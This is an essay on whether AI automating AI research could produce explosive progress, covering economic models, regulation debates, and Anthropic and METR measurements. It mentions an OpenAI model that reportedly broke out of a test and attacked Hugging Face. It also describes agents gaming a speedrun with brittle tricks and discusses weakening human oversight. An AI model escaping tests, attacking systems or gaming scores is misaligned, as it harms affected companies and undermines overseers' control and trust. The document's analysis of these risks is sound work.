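A rising ceiling is not enough for progress to keep accelerating, because research also gets harder. Suppose the ceiling quadruples while each further percentage gain in AI comes to require three times as much research. If duplicated work is not a problem, the fastest possible growth rate rises by a third. If each gain instead requires five times as much research, that rate falls by a fifth. When automation raises the ceiling more slowly than research gets harder, people eventually hold back the whole process, however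 productive AI becomes at its own tasks. Tadepalli says this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation. But his model allows an explosion without full automation if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

AI systems must also come to need less computing power to run. On a fixed stock of chips, an AI system that can do more tasks has less computing power for each. Progress can therefore slow even when people are no longer the constraint, unless efficiency improves fast enough to keep the automated workforce growing.

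Tadepalli's argument assumes that the human share can keep shrinking towards zero. If 5 percent of the tasks always required people, the ceiling would stop rising. Jones and Tonetti consider this case for the economy as a whole and find that growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Tadepalli answers only the objection about human labour, because he leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

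*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 study by Davidson and three other economists, describes how progress in one field of research can raise productivity in others, while higher output funds more research. Better hardware and higher earnings could therefore relieve a shortage of chips that better algorithms couldn't. But building hardware takes time, so even if a bottleneck didn't prevent the acceleration, it could delay it by years.

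### Slow benefits and early risks

People who expect a slow acceleration can still expect a very large change. Charles Jones thinks that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and that economic growth could well accelerate. In the simulations he ran with Tonetti, growth keeps speeding up for at least fifty years, although the effect on incomes is small for decades if AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

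Even if the weak-link argument is right, the dangers could still arrive quickly. Large economic benefits require machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, but damage to a single link can cause great harm. Charles Jones gives the example of an AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering, which might do little for overall growth but which a criminal could use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones has also argued for more investment in AI safety. By this reasoning, that investment would be worthwhile well before AI could do most people's work.

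## The case for ordinary adaptation and against early restrictions

Many writers think governments should avoid drastic restrictions on AI. Governments could still invest early in safety while leaving AI development largely unrestricted. Some of these writers expect society to have time to adapt, because they think even a transformative technology takes decades to change how people work. Others worry more that restrictions would delay benefits, protect established companies and help foreign rivals. These positions depend on different facts, and anyone who expects slow adaptation has less reason to rush AI development.

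### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but object to both hopes and fears that treat it as a separate species, able to act on its own and perhaps become superintelligent.

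In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes four stages between an invention and its full economic effect. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and early users learn how to work with them. In the last and slowest stage, organisations rebuild their work around the technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with it and changing nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop factories that took advantage of being able to deliver power wherever a machine needed it. Owners had to rearrange the floor around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers.

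Narayanan thinks this last stage has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, fit it into customers' systems, maintain it and answer for its faults. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast if nothing else changed.

Testing also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss products such as self-driving cars, whose developers have to learn from failures that occur in real conditions. Customers may not want products tested on them. Unpredictable failures are a particular problem. If an AI system succeeds 70 percent of the time, and always at the same tasks, a company could safely hand those tasks over. A system that might fail at any task on any day is of little use without supervision.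 Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

### What automated research would leave unchanged

Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could in principle break this pattern, but he says in remarks quoted by O'Reilly that he does not expect it to. In the keynote, he distinguishes four things that people often conflate: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none guarantees any of the others.

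A company might say that its AI had built its successor when a model had only proposed many small changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked. Researchers have automated that kind of search for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI would be much harder. Narayanan expects automated research to improve qualities that a program can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to struggle with creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. Like Benjamin Jones, he expects physical constraints such as long clinical trials to slow even a superintelligent system. Such a system also couldn't forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

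Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate understanding of the physical world. If he is right, automating research on language models might produce only better language models. This would limit how far AI systems could improve AI systems, but a system doesn't need human-level understanding of the physical world to write faster code or find security flaws.

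In September 2026 Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research work the company delegates to Claude. He wrote that delegating tasks is different from making faster progress. He argued that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that researchers who rely on similar AI models may end up with similar ideas. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people continue to do the work that connects these tasks, which is hard to formalise.

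Narayanan wants that human bottleneck to remain, because it gives people chances to check and redirect the research. He and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. An AI system might be able to run a company, but people decide whether to put it in charge. In the keynote, he says that a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems behaved exactly as intended. He therefore wants policy to prevent it.

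### Resilience before restriction

Slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate misuse, since a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) accept this, but they think defenders can keep up with attackers if governments invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

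Narayanan and Kapoor want a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of undemonstrated harms, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. The same applies if it burdens companies for what malicious users might do, or if a government imposes it through emergency powers instead of normal lawmaking. They don't reject every such measure. They consider export controls on chips modest, and they say that testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

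They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and governments have been able to enforce it partly because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted more than a few months' delay would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and require licenses for new releases. They fear that governments would then treat each new model as a reason for more control.

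The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, agrees with them about jobs but not about misuse. As they summarise his objection, AI develops dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling some products. It is hard to build resilience against an unknown threat.

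Even defenders who know about a threat may need more time to respond to it. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Meanwhile, companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined an effort to patch flaws that Mythos had found in important software. The restriction on access gave defenders time to build resilience, although Anthropic imposed it voluntarily.

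### When the AI company is the early adopter

The case for ordinary adaptation depends on people outside AI companies having time to respond, even if research inside them moves fast. But AI companies can use their own systems immediately, so the slow stages that Narayanan describes would do little to delay them. A system can also do damage before it has any customers. Leicht's *Locked Down* cites the internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

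The human bottleneck could also weaken gradually. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on a July 2025 workshop. It predicts that human oversight would probably decline as AI did more of the research (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 443*). Faster progress would also make it harder for people to notice problems, understand them and step in. Managers at Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, face a direct choice about how many human checks to keep, since each one slows the work down.

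In his September note, Narayanan says that human control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without people. He considers this a more important and practical target for regulation than limits on computing power. So although he expects little disruption from the automation that companies have now, he supports a rule against this future way of doing AI research.

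### Putting innovation first

People can oppose early rules even if they expect AI to spread quickly. Law & Liberty's op-ed *The Coming Acceleration* (2025) suggests that self-improving AI could spread in years where earlier technologies took decades. But it warns that every limit on research may deprive society of a breakthrough, and that strict preventive rules could drive the work underground, offshore or into authoritarian countries. Because the op-ed also calls for caution, its argument against excessive regulation leaves room for some regulation.

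*Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, argues that investors will stop funding American companies' research if the companies can't sell the results. Developers elsewhere would carry on, and the column predicts that advanced Chinese models will become cheap enough for many people to download and alter. It concludes that the United States needs its own laboratories at work just to understand capabilities that are coming anyway.

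Some critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most capable AI, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed. According to The Indian Express' *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that a market leader calling for a slowdown is also asking for an arrangement that protects its lead. But whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. A limit on everyone's pace could freeze the existing ranking, while reporting duties limited to the largest developers would not apply to a new company until it grew.

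Early rules can also become outdated. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could build an equally capable model with about 4 percent of the original amount, and the law would not cover it. Lawmakers could let an agency update the threshold, but this would give officials the discretion that many opponents of regulation fear.

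Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes US President Donald Trump as strongly against both pacing and any binding AI regulation. Yet his administration has intervened without such rules. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the administration imposed export controls on one leading AI company with little or no justification. An official has said that it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears that a government with such loosely defined powers could punish companies for the opinions their models express. A clear statute could therefore protect companies as well as restrict them.

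### What a delay would cost

The innovation-first argument depends on the factual claims that slower research would do a lot of harm and that rivals would use the time to catch up. Narayanan's work casts doubt on the first claim. He argues in the keynote that today's models already have enormous economic potential and that slow adaptation holds it back. He therefore strongly disagrees that the country that first reaches some milestone in AI capability will collect the economic rewards. If he is right, a year's pause in frontier research would do little economic harm in the near term, because firms would still be learning to use the models they had. The harm could be greater in fields where better models help directly, such as the search for new medicines.

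Supporters of early action take the threat from rivals seriously, so many of them want countries to act together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thinks slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it, but says that no such arrangement exists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), goes further. He believes no laboratory has made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they agree on shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

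Some rules might even help a country keep its lead. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American companies' trained models, though he offers no proof. If it is, American research at full speed also helps China, and a law requiring companies to secure their models would protect the lead that opponents of regulation want to keep.

### Dean Ball's intermediate position

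Dean Ball takes the automation of AI research as seriously as many supporters of early action do but, like its opponents, distrusts regulators. He was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*). He wrote two essays on recursive self-improvement in February 2026, before joining OpenAI.

Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, expects the effective workforce of each leading company to grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He reasons that much of AI research is software engineering, which AI systems already do well. He is less sure how much these workers would achieve. Amodei estimates that a company's research makes the same computing power go about four times as far each year. Ball doubts that ten times as many researchers would find ten times the gains, since people may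 already be finding most of the practical ones. Automated researchers might only double the rate of improvement, or raise it by a fifth.

Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, considers what governments should do. In his cautious case, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the most dramatic case, something like superintelligence arrives between a few months and a couple of years after serious automation begins. He expects an outcome between the two, and says policymakers should pay most attention to the uncertainty.

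Ball opposed mandatory safety and security standards at that time. He doubted that officials could design good ones and thought a bad attempt would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable. He wanted independent experts to check whether companies did what they said. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, but neither law provides for such checks. Within a day of OpenAI's release of a new model that February, an AI safety group accused the company of breaking the California law. No trusted institution existed to settle the question, so people argued about it online.

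Ball modelled his proposal on financial auditing. Private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, would verify AI companies' public claims about safety and security, publish findings and help write technical standards. They could also report to the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. Congress could set up this system by law, or an insurer could start it without legislation by covering an AI company's legal liability only if the company passed verification. Ball thought it would be time to do this within a year or two. He warned that the cost might keep new companies out, that the industry might capture its auditors, and that the audits might become a formality. He also disclosed a small equity stake in an AI insurance start-up.

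Such audits would leave each company free to choose its own safeguards, so a company that promised little could pass every audit and still be dangerous. Supporters of early action therefore want governments to have further measures ready. Ball has since moved towards their position. In his Hyperdimensional post *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports requiring the largest companies to embed outside evaluators in their development teams, report loss-of-control incidents and maintain rigorous cybersecurity.

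In that post Ball still opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, which he calls "weak recursion" and compares to metalsmiths using iron to make more iron. Companies also rely on it for safety, for example when one AI system monitors another. "Strong recursion", in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, would be new in history, and he wants laws that keep people in control.

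Ball and Narayanan therefore draw the line in nearly the same place, at AI development without effective human control. It may be hard to tell when a company has crossed that line. In February Ball wrote that automation was unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and would happen almost entirely out of public view. If people's share of the work shrinks a little with each new model, outside evaluators would need to be in place well before the last human check disappears.

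## How much AI speeds up AI research today, and how soon more could be automated

AI already speeds up AI research, but probably by less than the largest figures suggest. Engineers at Anthropic produce eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and the company's research staff think they get about four times as much done as they would without AI. But an outside assessment in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

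### More code and faster staff

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code by itself. Anthropic counts only lines that go into production and that it can trace to Claude in its records. Its leaders have also quoted 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

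The amount of code the typical engineer merged each day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the number of lines doesn't measure the quality of the code.

The amount of code can grow much faster than research advances, even when the code is good, because people use more code when it takes less effort to produce. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so Claude did not save the company four years of research. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that even much faster human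 programmers would write less code than people with AI do, because writing by hand would still take more effort and they would put their extra speed into other work.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

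People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Better tools may explain much of the difference, but the survey relied on workers' own estimates, while the trial measured their productivity. A good experiment would compare similar researchers with and without AI, but METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run one that gives an accurate answer.

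### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI "collaborates", which Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes as doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

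Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026. The share had been below 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 percent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They describe research better than a count of lines of code does, but Narayanan's objection that delegating work doesn't necessarily speed it up still applies. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

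In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The growth is impressive, but the share must have started at 1 percent or less.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Claude does best when someone has already defined success, and it has improved quickly at one such task, speeding up the training code for a small model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training.

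Claude can also design experiments. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

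Choosing a research direction is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, then asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

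Anthropic's staff disagree about how close Claude is to replacing a colleague. Four of the 18 surveyed thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Such small surveys are weak evidence for a decision about safety. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's claims about automated research, including its conclusion that this automation posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do R&D in key areas. METR also recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys.

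### What agents achieve alone

METR has compared how much it costs AI agents and people to make the same research progress. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of their methods have spread to much larger models. By April 2026, the contest had credited four recent records to AI agents, according to METR's history of the contest (METR, 2026).

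METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1 percent faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models work alone on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Below that budget, the agent would make more progress than the person.

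GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best and made training about 1.5 percent faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. The changes that the contest's maintainer would have accepted made up only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target score. By comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 of labour into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed very little.

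The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If the human work needed to make training 1 percent faster costs $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120.

Newer models may also do much better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports the company's own tests of 18 models on a related task, in which Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap the company measured, Opus 5 closed 54 percent and Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent.

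If an agent is cheaper than a person for the first $3,300, it might seem that a company could run it twice and get twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but cannot reach the upper branches. In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

share of apples left = b × e^(−h−a) + (1 − b) × e^(−h)

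Here b is the share of apples within the robot's reach, h is human effort and a is the robot's effort. Suppose the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples and people do nothing. The robot's first unit of effort picks 25 percent of all the apples, and its second picks only another 9 percent. Further effort can't bring the total above 40 percent.

A more capable model can find harder improvements, so each new generation brings another burst of progress. Whether these bursts grow or shrink depends on how many fairly simple improvements researchers have missed. Some signs suggest they have missed quite a few. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small training program that he had already tuned. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Google reports that its AlphaEvolve agent made an important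 part of the training code for its Gemini models 23 percent faster.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Tests of agents working alone don't measure the gains from people and AI working together, which is mainly how Anthropic's researchers use Claude. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this collaboration has made the company's models improve faster. It published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

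*Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives the main estimates. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR's wider range, which allows for more kinds of uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

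METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share highly uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier level.

The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

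Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

In informal polls on Slack, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they are even roughly right, something other than staff time, perhaps the supply of chips for experiments, is keeping the company's overall progress from speeding up as much. They may also be overestimating how much faster they work. Public evidence is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

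### The 15 percent threshold

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain or the start of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold between the two. In their model, progress crosses it when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

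They set returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5 by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power that went into training them. This means that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The missing number is how much each point raises research productivity:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

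Each ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points and makes research about 1 percent more productive, which is just enough to produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency.

The paper estimates that each point has actually been worth about 9 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 percent, and the effect fades with each round. The estimate is based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave researchers no clear advantage at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, comes to about fourfold. At the 15 percent threshold, researchers would have become about nine times as productive over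 the same period.

The fourfold figure is a weak basis for this estimate. It comes from staff opinions about Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8, and the authors think it is very likely too high. Even if staff were four times as productive, research as a whole would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on chips. On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the authors think each point is worth more now than at the start.

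The other inputs are also uncertain. The value of 6.5 depends on algorithmic advances helping small and large models equally, but research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they help large models more. Published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency start at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, and go up to tenfold. Research effort may be growing faster than threefold now that companies use so much AI for coding, but they do not publish how they divide their research spending. The table applies the same formula to different growth rates, including a fivefold growth in research effort that is only an illustration.

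| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the present 9 percent already exceeds the threshold. If research effort grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, 9 percent is less than half of what is needed. The calibration therefore only weakly supports the authors' view that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself. In a research note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

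### When AI could do longer projects

Forecasts often start from METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, however long the model takes.

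According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says that horizons now double roughly every four months, whereas they used to double every seven. If this continues, it expects that in 2027 AI systems will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks.

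If the same trend continues, the horizon would reach months-long projects by the middle of 2028. It would double seven times between March 2026 and July 2028, from 12 hours to about 1,500, or nine months of full-time work. This result is very sensitive to even modest changes in the assumed rate. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double only four times, to about 190 hours, or five weeks.

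The measurements may not support such a long extrapolation. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. The data can be thin even within the measured range. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025. The task topics are also public, so a company could train its models for them, perhaps unintentionally. And success on software tasks might not carry over to a months-long research project, where part of the work is finding a question worth pursuing.

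Some forecasters estimate the chance of a particular event instead of extending a trend. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8 percent.

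These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. An AI system might be able to build its successor while a shortage of chips kept growth from tripling, so Clark and the superforecasters could all be right. The METR study is also older than nearly all the evidence in this section, and its participants might give higher numbers now. But forecasters still disagree about whether AI will develop good research judgement and how much a shortage of computing power would slow progress. Experts at CSET's workshop also disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was.

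### The missing data

Companies could publish much of the information that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They also ask how much computing power went into training recent models, because public estimates have been poor since 2024.

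Experiments could show whether a shortage of computing power is slowing AI research. A company could randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips, although this would be expensive. Adding AI agents instead of people would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, chips are not yet a serious constraint.

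Anthropic plans to keep publishing its automation index, and in November McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace within weeks. Comparable figures from other developers would show whether Anthropic is typical. Cunningham and colleagues most need to know how much more research gets done with a more capable model, which requires a different test. For example, a company could randomly give half its teams a new model and the rest the old one. If the new model scored two ECI points higher, the teams using it would have to get about 30 percent more research done than the others to meet the threshold in the central calibration.

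## Whether the feedback loop could sustain itself

The 15 percent threshold applies to research that people and AI systems do together. If AI systems did all of it, the returns to research effort, r, would largely determine whether progress kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The best-known central estimates of r are above 1, but they come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly. A simple correction for this puts them all below 1. Whether the correction is right depends mainly on how much AI researchers could achieve without more computing power for experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

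### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), a post for Epoch AI. They compared growth in research effort with the improvement in software over the same period. If effort doubles, r is 1 if software becomes twice as good and 2 if it becomes four times as good.

They measured software by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. They measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

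Chan and colleagues also give ranges that have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. For language models, the range is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so progress there could plausibly fade even if AI did all the research.

Papers are a rough measure of effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI from late 2022, when it released ChatGPT. They estimate that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language model training tripled. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Computing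 power takes roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so it gets two-thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This calculation leaves out university research, which OpenAI also draws on. Universities have probably added researchers and chips more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

### Why r could be higher or lower

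Growth in computing power can bias estimates of r upward. Suppose research effort in some field grows fourfold while its software becomes eight times as good. Effort has doubled twice and quality three times, so r appears to be 1.5. But if one of the doublings in quality depended on companies having more chips, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have achieved only two, and r would be 1.

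Leaving out post-training, by contrast, makes the estimate of r too low. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to reason through a problem. If it added a fourth doubling that the estimate missed, the true r in the example would be 2. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole process is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which gives an r of 2.0 in the OpenAI calculation.

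Research tends to get harder as a field advances, though this does not necessarily rule out an explosion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took more and more research effort. AI follows the same pattern. Ho and Whitfill estimate that β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, averages about 1, so a team of constant size would take about twice as long over each doubling in software quality as over the previous one.

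But under full automation the team would grow as the software improved, and r takes that into account. Bloom and his co-authors' results are also hard to compare directly with r for AI labour. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's group measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people.

### What happens if r is below 1

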